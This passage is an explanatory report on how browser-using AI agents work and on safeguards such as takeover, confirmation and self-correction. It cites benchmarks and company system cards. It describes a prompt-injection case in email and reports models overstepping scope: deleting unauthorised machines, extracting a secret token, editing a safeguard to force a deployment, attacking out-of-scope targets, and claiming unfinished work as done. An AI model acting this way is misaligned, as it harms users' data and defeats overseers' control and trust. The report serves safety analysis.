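# Human takeover, confirmation and self-correction as safeguards for AI agents that browse the web

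## How a web-browsing agent works and what can go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with pointer movements and keystrokes. With a browser, it can do much of what a person does on the web, such as comparing prices, filling in forms or answering email, often in accounts where the user has already signed in. It can make mistakes there, such as placing the wrong order, and text that strangers have written on web pages can mislead it.

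Companies that make these agents rely on a few safeguards. The agent corrects its own mistakes, hands control of the browser to the user for sensitive steps, and asks the user to confirm before it does something hard to undo. Training and monitoring are meant to keep malicious pages from manipulating it. Each safeguard can fail, and much of the published evidence on how often they fail comes from the companies themselves.

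### From request to checkout

Operator, the browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025, works in a loop of perception, reasoning and action, according to *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's post about the model behind it. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the running record it works from. The model reasons in writing about what the current and earlier screenshots show and what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot shows the result, and the loop repeats until the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

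OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, uses shopping for shoes as an example to work through the risks. Suppose the user types a request with a size and a price limit. The agent searches, reads the results off the screen and clicks through to a shop. It picks a size, and the next screenshot should show that size highlighted. If another size is highlighted, the agent can click again, which is a simple form of self-correction. At checkout the shop requires a password and a card number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should then ask for a takeover, in which the person operates the browser directly and the system takes no screenshots of what they enter. When the person hands back control, the agent continues to the order button, where it should ask for confirmation because the next click spends money. The whole run,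 including the pauses, is one session.

Nothing in this loop independently checks that the shoes are the ones the user meant. If the agent picks the wrong shoes early on, every later page will still look normal, with a valid item in the basket, a valid total and a working order button.

GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, can work from screenshots, from the page's underlying structure, or by writing code that controls the browser, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Code is often cheaper. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), found that the top models scored about two points higher on office tasks with code tools than with the browser, at a half to a third of the cost. Screenshots remain useful because they work on almost anything built for people, including old internal systems that software can't access any other way.

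### Why a screen is hard to secure

When a program queries a shop through an interface designed for software, it gets the price in a field marked as the price. If an agent works from screenshots, the price, a customer's review, an advertisement and a sentence written to mislead the agent all arrive in the same unlabelled image, and the model has to infer which parts are information and which are attempts to give it orders.

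A blanket rule to ignore instructions on web pages would not help much, because the agent needs to follow some of them. For example, it should change what it does next when it reads that a size has sold out or that a form requires a postcode. Having the agent read the page's text or code instead of an image of the page does not solve the problem, because an attacker can write instructions there too.

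Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from the user's task. In a mild example from OpenAI, a user told Operator to open Gmail and check email. One message contained a request to complete a survey, which the user had not asked for. Operator reported the message and asked whether it should open the link and take the survey. OpenAI presents this as a successful defence, and the user did get a chance to say no. But Operator described the email as coming from the user and the survey as something the user had requested. The model had apparently accepted the message as the user's instruction, and no harm resulted because it asked before acting.

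### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorts the risks by which party is "misaligned", meaning not acting as it should. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be hostile. Refusals and usage policies deal mainly with harmful users. Takeover, confirmation and self-correction matter most when the user's request is honest, so from here on this report focuses on model mistakes and hostile websites.

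Prompt injection and model mistakes overlap more than the list suggests. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI classes prompt injection as a model mistake, which is reasonable enough, since a hostile page does no harm of this kind unless the model follows its instructions. If a private email has gone to a stranger, the user may not be able to tell which of the two was the cause.

I would still keep them apart when reading the numbers.

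An error rate measured on typical errands is a fair guide to future errands of the same kind. A low success rate for known attacks is a less reliable guide to future attacks, because attackers can study a defence and tailor their pages to it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announces a rival product, reports that almost no test attacks succeeded but still calls prompt injection "a moving target".

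### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI measured how often the model behind Operator went wrong by itself. The company ran it on 100 prompts resembling the jobs it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily reverse 8 of them, within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

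- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk.
- It did the same thing in a second case.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

These are dull, clerical errors, and that is what makes them awkward. The medication reminder looks fine until the day somebody misses a dose.

One hundred prompts is a small sample. If they are treated as a random draw with at most one error per prompt, the 95% interval is roughly 8 to 21% for all errors and 2 to 11% for serious ones. The prompts were also OpenAI's guess at what people would ask, and phrasing affected the results. In OpenAI's trials, the agent found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did not. Still, a serious error in about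 one task out of twenty was too many for a product with access to people's email. OpenAI's main safeguard was to have the agent ask users for confirmation, which it credits with cutting the risk by about 90%.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The nearest current counterpart is an internal safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, built from computer-use tasks that the company selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 2.4%, where lower is better. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, scored 22.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5%. These runs left out the extra protections that OpenAI normally adds in its products. Because the tasks were chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the 2.4% can't be compared with the 13 errors to calculate a rate of progress, but the gap between Astra and Sol on the same test is large.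 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

The leading agents now make few errors on ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis gave them 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the best agent scored 98% using only screenshots. Most of the lost points came from misreading the page, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway. Operator similarly tended to copy long, random-looking strings by reading them off the screen, even when it could have used copy and paste, and got them wrong. If an agent does not detect that it has misread something, nothing prompts it to correct the error or call for help.

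### The safeguards and what they depend on

The safeguards differ most usefully in who or what has to work for them to succeed.

| Safeguard | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | The agent notices and repairs its own error within the session. | The model |
| Training against injections | Developers teach the model to recognise and ignore planted instructions. | The model |
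| Task refusal | The agent declines certain high-risk jobs, such as bank transfers. | The model |
| Monitor | A separate model inspects what the agent sees or does and can pause it. | A second model |
| Confirmation | The agent asks the user to approve a specific action before taking it. | The model to ask, the person to judge |
| Takeover | The person operates the agent's browser while the agent stops acting. | The person, and often the model to ask |
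| Watch mode | The software pauses the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user stops watching. | The person |
| Logged-out mode | The agent browses without access to the user's signed-in accounts. | Restricted access |
| Site limits | The software blocks some websites or asks the user before opening new ones. | Restricted access, sometimes with the person's approval |

Safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same thing, such as the model noticing its own mistake. A model that has mistaken one recipient for another may neither correct the address nor ask the user about it. Restricting the agent's access is less vulnerable to this problem. An agent that isn't signed in to the user's email account cannot send mail from it, even if nobody notices an attack, but it also cannot do tasks that require doing so.

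The safeguards also cover some risks better than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), written for Operator's successor, lists six safeguards against prompt injection: safety training, automated monitors and filters, confirmations, watch mode, limits on network access, and switching off ChatGPT's memory of the user. It lists only two against the agent's own mistakes: confirmations and watch mode. One of those mistakes is failing to ask for confirmation, which confirmations cannot catch, so the remaining safeguard is a person watching the screen. The software developer Simon Willison had a similar complaint about OpenAI's next browsing product, ChatGPT Atlas, whose main defence seemed to him to be expecting users to watch it carefully at all times.

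### The products

Anthropic released a computer-use beta in 2024, before OpenAI had released its own agent, as Forlini recalls in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025 with Operator, which used its own remote browser and was initially available to US subscribers to the Pro plan. By OpenAI's figures, Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer work on which people score 72.4%.

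On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the addition of a text browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to apps such as Gmail. OpenAI acknowledged that the broader tools and larger user base made the overall risk higher than Operator's. On October 21, 2025, it released ChatGPT Atlas, a full web browser for macOS. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes the browser's agent mode as a preview for paying users, who could run it logged out.

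Computer use became a built-in ability of OpenAI's general-purpose models with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI reported that the model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the earlier benchmark, above the human score. Developers could write their own confirmation policies, so two products running the same model might ask for approval at different moments. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, 2026, with computer use as one of its main selling points.

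Almost all of the product names have since changed. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and announced the end of Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. The help page *ChatGPT agent* now also directs users of that product to ChatGPT Work.

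ChatGPT Work can use the web in several ways. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, with its own cookies and sign-ins, for subscribers to most paid plans. On the desktop, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, Work can operate desktop apps, a browser inside the ChatGPT app, or the user's regular Chrome, including sites where the user has already signed in. Rijo reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) that Work mode can act in open Chrome tabs, while the ordinary Chat mode can only read them.

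Anthropic's equivalent is Claude in Chrome, an extension for subscribers to its paid plans. It began as a pilot in August 2025 and became generally available a year later. It uses the user's existing logins. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists it as available in Chrome's side panel and in two other products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, also has a separate browser that has no access to the user's own tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*.

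OpenAI and Anthropic now require less supervision from users. OpenAI's Operator paused on email sites when the user looked away. The company's cloud browser now keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Anthropic lets Claude act in Chrome without the user approving every step, while a second model, called a classifier, checks each action against the user's request and labels it safe or unsafe. Users can turn off automatic approval.

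Other large companies have entered the same market. At the time of Anthropic's 2025 pilot, eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* named Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge as competitors. In February 2026, Perplexity added a system that operates a virtual computer.

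## Self-correction by the agent during a session

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it claimed that the agent could correct its own mistakes and would hand control back to the user if it got stuck. In its post about the model behind Operator, OpenAI attributed this ability to GPT-4o's image understanding combined with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. OpenAI also said that the model's written reasoning helps it evaluate what it sees, track intermediate steps and adapt to the unexpected.

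That is plausible, but the post doesn't measure self-correction. The closest evidence is that the model's OSWorld score rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps. The model may have used the extra steps to fix mistakes, or it may just have needed more time to finish. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, with a lot of trial and error, in an online HTML editor, a kind of interface it had rarely seen in training.

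### What counts as self-correction

In self-correction, the agent repairs its own error within the session and without human help. This takes three steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the action that caused it, and repairing the result. Suppose an agent shopping for shoes has set the price filter too high. It has to notice that the pair in the basket costs too much, trace this to the filter, then reset the filter and replace the pair. If it only swaps the pair for another from the same list, the filter is still wrong and the new pair may also cost too much.

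Retrying a click that didn't register is simpler than self-correction, because the action was right and there is nothing to diagnose. An agent that asks for help may have noticed a problem, but it leaves the repair to a person. Ignoring an injected instruction prevents an error, but an agent that starts to follow one and then backs out has corrected itself. Self-correction also differs from undoing harm, since an agent that has sent a private file to the wrong people can't get it back by fixing its own work.

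### A benchmark built from failed sessions

Most benchmarks start an agent on a clean desktop and count the tasks it finishes, so they barely measure what it does after a mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started agents in the middle of sessions that had already gone wrong.

The researchers used 184 long tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark that simulates one person's computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a shop, an email inbox and a calendar. Six agents attempted every task three times. When an agent failed all three attempts, the researchers kept the one that came closest to succeeding, which gave them 619 failures averaging about 60 steps. Annotators marked the root cause of each failure, meaning the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They also repaired unrelated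 slips before that point, so each session contained exactly one error to find.

The researchers then replayed each session to the error itself and, where the session was long enough, to points 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps later. This produced 2,250 starting points. The agent that had made the error resumed from each one, with the earlier steps presented as its own history and only the 20 most recent screenshots in view. It did so once under each of three conditions:

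- **Not told:** The agent received only an instruction to continue and complete the task.
- **Told that an error exists:** It learned that an earlier step had caused the task to fail, but not which one.
- **Told where the error is:** It learned the step, the application and the type of error.

A run counted as a recovery only if the agent went on to meet every requirement of the task. The paper gives the number of further steps the agents had as 100 in the main text but 200 in an appendix.

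The annotators sorted the root causes into 12 fault types in four groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Fault types |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 21.2% | Inventing data (9.1%); working on the wrong dates, records or objects (8.1%); misunderstanding the goal (3.9%) |
| Perception | 36.1% | Taking an action that achieves nothing (12.6%); misjudging progress (9.7%); misreading the state of a page or application (8.0%); misreading a visible detail (5.8%) |
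| Execution | 19.1% | Choosing the wrong control (7.3%); clicking or typing in the wrong place (6.0%); entering the wrong text or value (5.8%) |
| Termination | 23.5% | Running out of steps (12.7%); stopping too early (10.8%) |

Only the execution errors are the kind of slip people usually imagine, such as a misplaced click. Many of the other errors leave the screen looking normal. For example, one agent had to report the wage from the most recent tax return on file. It opened the 2023 return although the 2024 return was on the same page, and every later screenshot showed a genuine tax return. Across the benchmark, 60% of errors became apparent only at the final step.

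### Scores

The first column of figures gives the share of MyPCBench tasks each agent completed from a fresh start. The other columns cover only each agent's failed sessions.

| Agent | Fresh start | Noticed without being told | Recovered: not told | Recovered: told an error exists | Recovered: told where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
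| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The benchmark includes a task only after three failed attempts, and it defines the root cause as an error that the agent did not undo. It therefore excludes errors that the agents routinely catch, so the scores do not show that GPT 5.5 corrects only a fifth of all its mistakes. GPT 5.5's score is also based on just 27 failures, replayed from 69 starting points. Neither GPT 5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 is still its maker's newest model.

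A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored the runs. In a sample of 245 runs that people also scored, the model and the people each found 29 recoveries but agreed on only 22. The totals look sound, but a difference of four or five recoveries between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Across all six agents, recoveries rose from 102 to 145 when the agents were told that an error existed, and to 226 when they were also told where it was. About a third of the gain came from the warning and two-thirds from the location, so a user who says only that there is a mistake gives less help than one who points to it.

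The three strongest agents still failed in 58 to 69% of runs when they knew where the error was. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that repair itself is hard. I think that is partly right, but a recovery also required the agent to finish a task it had already failed three times. Some of those runs probably failed for reasons unrelated to the repair.

Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. When agents resumed immediately after the error, they recovered from 33 execution errors without help, and hints did not raise that number. An agent can see a misplaced click in the next screenshot without a hint. Warning the agents led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from perception errors, presumably because the agents looked again at what they had misread. Agents recovered from no planning errors without help, since the screen can look as the agent expects even when the plan is wrong.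 Telling them the location of the error led to 23 further recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors. Agents that had stopped too early or run out of steps almost never recovered under any condition.

Errors are harder to correct at their source when a task spans several applications. For example, a wrong figure from the bank may be copied into a memo and then a post, and the agent may correct the post but not the memo. In 1,539 such cases, agents returned to the application where the error began 33% of the time without help, 39% after a warning and 93% when told where it began. No run recovered without going back, and only about one in ten of those that went back recovered. However, most of the runs that went back came from the three weaker agents.

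Agents were also less likely to recover when they started further past the error. They recovered in 48 of 619 runs that began at the error, 5 of 247 that began 20 steps later, and none of the 180 that began 25 steps later. The researchers attribute the final drop largely to the agent's 20-image memory no longer including the screenshot of the error, but a drop from five recoveries to none could also be due to chance.

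### Recovery as a trained skill

Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, which raised its unaided recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training it on error-free sessions instead raised its fresh-start score from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. An agent trained only on error-free sessions does not seem to learn how to recover from errors. These results give some support to OpenAI's explanation for Operator, since reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes, but the experiment used a different training method and a different model.

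In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took sessions that agents had completed successfully, deliberately steered them off course, and checked whether the agents returned to the earlier, correct state. Agents rarely tried to do so when left to continue on their own. When the researchers told them to restore a particular earlier state and showed them what it looked like, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. With this instruction, agents didn't have to notice the error or work out which state to return to, so the gain suggests that they have some ability to repair errors that they don't use unprompted. The test would not count an agent as having recovered if it fixed the problem without returning to the earlier state.

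Adding a recovery step helped much less on full tasks. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, these differences are close to noise. Still, the researchers' explanation for the decline is reasonable: an agent that is bad at recovering can turn one error into several.

### When the harm is already done

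Some errors cause harm before anyone notices them. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should respond to such harm in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. They assumed that something else had already detected the harm, so their results cover only the recovery.

They began with a user study. A language model generated 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with plans for dealing with it. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices, giving 40 responses in all. From these the researchers derived eight criteria:

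- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it keeps to the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids causing new harm
- how well it communicates what happened
- how far it respects the user's choices

A larger group of 230 people then used the criteria to judge 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. Their priorities also changed with the situation. For example, they gave more weight to communication and respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support.

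People often disagreed about which cleanup plan was better. Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. Some of it may come from careless rating or from plans that were hard to tell apart, but either way, these ratings are a poor basis for an agent to choose a plan without asking the person affected.

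The team also built BackBench, a set of 50 cleanup tasks on a simulated desktop, and used it to compare three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked as normal. The other two each generated ten plans and picked one, the first using a model that applied the eight criteria and the second using a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments. People preferred the cleanup by the version with the trained model to the ordinary agent's about 67% of the time, and the cleanup by the version that applied the criteria 61% of the time. Because people were only comparing two attempts, the one they preferred may still leave some of the harm in place.

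### Avoiding accidental data destruction

An agent that overwrites the only copy of a file may be unable to restore it, so OpenAI tests whether its models avoid such damage. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which user changes and data are placed in the agent's workspace, and the agent must do its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 0.83 for avoiding damage, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 for avoiding damage and also getting the task right.

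The combined score is more useful, because an agent can avoid destroying data by doing nothing. If both scores cover the same tasks, Sol avoided destroying data but failed the task in 39% of them. The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI used extra cautionary prompts with earlier models but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. The test also appears to involve coding work, so the scores may not apply to browser agents.

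OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different, more directly relevant test. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that invited mistakes. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. With those instructions, the rate was 0.0% for both models.

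### Three cases

A wrong filter noticed before checkout is among the easiest errors for an agent to correct, because nothing outside the session has changed and the agent can reset the filter in a click or two. If the agent ticked the wrong box by accident, the mistake is visible in the next screenshot, but the benchmark's planning errors suggest that the agent is unlikely to notice without help if it misunderstood the request.

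In OpenAI's 100-prompt test of Operator, the agent once emailed the wrong person. An agent may easily notice such a mistake but have no way to repair it. It can ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't make them forget it. The mistake in one BackBench scenario is slightly easier to repair. An agent has posted a link to a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel. In the cleanup that Li and colleagues show, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file with the right team and explains the mistake. Someone may still have opened the file before the cleanup. An apology or correction is itself a new message to other people, so the agent should ask the user before sending it.

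Self-correction is hardest when the page an agent would use to check its work is misleading. A hostile shop can display a total that differs from what it will charge, so rechecking the page only confirms the false total. A page can also mislead without an attacker. Bang and colleagues point out that a hidden settings file can change while the screenshot stays identical, so they judged a recovery partly by replaying the rest of the task to see whether it still worked. An agent in a real account usually can't test a purchase this way. It needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the bank's record of the payment, which appears only after the money has gone.

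### Persistence beyond the user's intent

To recover from a failure, an agent has to treat it as a problem to solve and try another route. But some obstacles are there on purpose. It makes sense for the agent to try again when a page times out, but not when a page denies it access.

OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's responses in past coding sessions by its own staff to estimate how the model would behave inside the company. It found that Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and said Sol could be "overly persistent" in pursuing the user's goals. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

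From the agent's side, that looks a lot like self-correction, because it met an obstacle, worked out a probable cause and found a way round it. But there was no check that the new action was still one the user had approved. OpenAI suspects that the extra persistence contributed to Sol's higher rate of serious overreach, especially at the highest reasoning settings, and found that instructions stressing persistence could make the overreach worse. It describes the overall rate as low and advises users to supervise long coding sessions.

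GPT-6 Astra did considerably better than Sol when OpenAI tested how they reacted to access errors and similar barriers in office work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the additional protections it uses in its products. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra showed signs of recognising a test more often than Sol, which could make its results look better, but the gap remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

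The remaining failures are of the same type. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to deploy an emergency change, it edited a safeguard that would have blocked the deployment. OpenAI also cannot count on each new model being better than the last. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported in late September that the company was holding back Astra's successor because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers a newer Astra.

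Stating limits explicitly in an agent's instructions seems to help it stay within them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

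## Human takeover of the browser

When an agent can't or shouldn't do a step, the person can take over the browser and do it themselves instead of just approving it. They then hand control back to the agent.

### How a takeover begins

Some takeovers are planned. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over whenever a task required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated software. This takes little judgement, because a password box is easy to recognise. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its browser agent may also ask the user to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent could do any of these with a click, but they commit the user to something.

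An agent may also ask for a takeover because it is stuck. Operator was meant to do this, as is OpenAI's current cloud browser. Bytebot, an agent that operates a whole desktop, switches to takeover automatically when it marks a task as needing help, according to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*. To do this, the agent has to recognise that it is failing, which is much harder than recognising a password box. In Hu and colleagues' recovery experiments, even the best agent usually missed its own error without a hint.

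Finally, the user can take over without being asked, which Operator, Gemini and Bytebot allow at any time. This can catch an error that the agent has missed, but only if the user is watching and notices it.

### One takeover from start to finish

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has put a pair of shoes in the basket, and the shop now requires a login. A takeover would go roughly like this:

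1. The agent stops at the login page and asks the user to take over.
2. The user opens the agent's browser and takes control. In Gemini Agent, which works in a browser on Google's computers, the user taps "Open" and then "Take control", according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.
3. The user checks the site's address, types the password and enters a security code if the shop sends one.
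4. The user hands back control. Gemini Agent requires two taps for this, "End control" and then "Resume".
5. The agent takes a new screenshot and continues towards the order button.

The last step is harder than it looks. If the product takes no screenshots during the takeover, the agent's record jumps from the login page to whatever is on the screen at the handback. Browser Use, which sells browser agents to developers, tells them that the agent sees the browser in whatever state the person left it. Before its next click, the agent therefore needs to check several things:

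- whether the login worked, and which account is active
- whether the browser is still on the right site and page
- whether the basket still holds the right shoes at the right price, since logging in can bring back an old basket or a different delivery address
- whether the user has already placed the order, which the agent might otherwise place again

If the total has changed, any approval the user gave before the takeover is out of date too. The user can check some of this themselves. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises people to review the active account before letting ChatGPT continue.

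Resuming sometimes fails. OpenAI warned users of ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, that the agent might have to restart the run or ask them to take over again. Taking control can fail too. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get logins to work in Safari on a Mac. At times the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the screen was frozen or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer logged in to one site easily and to another after solving several CAPTCHAs.

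### The password and the account

OpenAI promised that during a takeover Operator "does not collect or screenshot information entered by the user", and made a similar promise for ChatGPT agent. These promises matter because OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's other screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted them, and a limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse. If a password never reaches the model, a malicious page also can't trick the model into revealing it.

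The promise protects the password, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the account. After a login, the website leaves a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that this cookie can be enough to enter the account without the password or the security code. Once the user hands back control, the agent can read the account's order history, change its delivery address or spend money with a saved card. Screenshots also resume, so the next one could capture a card number left visible in a form.

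The login can also outlast the session. OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires or the user clears the site's data in ChatGPT's settings. The MacStories reviewer logged in on an iPhone and could then use the same accounts through ChatGPT on a Mac. A user who meant to give the agent access for one task may have given it access for weeks, a risk that logged-out mode avoids.

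OpenAI has changed its approach to logins more than once. When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could not sign in or pay, and OpenAI told users that a task would stop if a site required either. On August 25, the company added a secure sign-in form that sends the user's username and password straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see these credentials and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The user doesn't have to operate the browser to sign in, but can still take over manually for CAPTCHAs and other obstacles. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser does not repeat Operator's promise about screenshots for these manual takeovers.

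OpenAI has begun to replace takeover with approval for payments. Its *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13. The user reviews the shop, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet supplies a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. This should remove some of the risk of handing control back and forth, but the user still has to notice if the agent has put the wrong items in the basket. The wallet is rolling out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

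### Products that record the takeover, and products that don't

Microsoft's Researcher agent comes closest to Operator's rule. It runs on a temporary virtual computer, and the user takes control through a secure screen-sharing connection, according to a post on Microsoft's blog (gauravanand, *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). An independent blogger who tried the agent reported that it takes no screenshots from the time the user takes control until the user hands it back (futurework.blog, *Researcher Agent with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Microsoft says it discards the session when the user finishes. The agent can still use the account during the session, but the login does not carry over to the next one.

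Google's position is less clear. Gemini Agent may ask the user to take control when a site needs a password or payment details, and Google saves the resulting login cookies for later sessions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists cookies and screen captures among the data it collects from the remote browser, with no exception for takeovers. That entry leaves open whether Google captures passwords typed during a takeover.

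Gemini in Chrome can often avoid the takeover because it works in the user's own browser, where many accounts are already signed in. With permission, it can also have Google's password manager fill in a saved login without showing the password to the agent. Claude in Chrome also relies on existing logins, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking and healthcare.

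Unlike Operator, Bytebot records the takeover so that the agent can learn from what the person did. It logs every click and keystroke and takes a screenshot for each action. A user can demonstrate how to find an invoice in a supplier's portal, for example, and then ask the agent to repeat it. Users are warned not to enter anything they don't want captured, and can log in through a separate, unrecorded desktop tab. Despite the clear warning, a user who is used to ChatGPT agent could easily type a password where it will be recorded.

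AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a browser for agents and says a person can watch and intervene through its live view. Developers can also turn on recording, which according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* captures user actions and page changes and stores them for later viewing. AWS's *Session replay programmatic examples* includes a sample tool that combines automatic recording with controls to take and release the browser. Developers who use recording should find out exactly what it contains before asking a user to type a password.

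### Four hundred sessions with real users

The companies describe how takeover is supposed to work, but they have published little about when people use it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, for a total of 400 sessions. Participants all did the same ten tasks from an existing benchmark, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves.

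The agent was CowPilot, a Chrome extension running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The participants were all between 20 and 30 years old and familiar with AI agents. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst sessions. Most of their own tasks were low-stakes. About 58% were searches for information, and under 5% involved shopping or booking services.

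Guo and colleagues report 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would mean that people took about a third of the steps. However, they also report that people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps per session in benchmark tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in tasks of their own. These averages imply only about 500 human steps, or roughly a sixth of the total. They don't explain the difference.

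The researchers found three main reasons for stepping in, based on participants' notes and comments:

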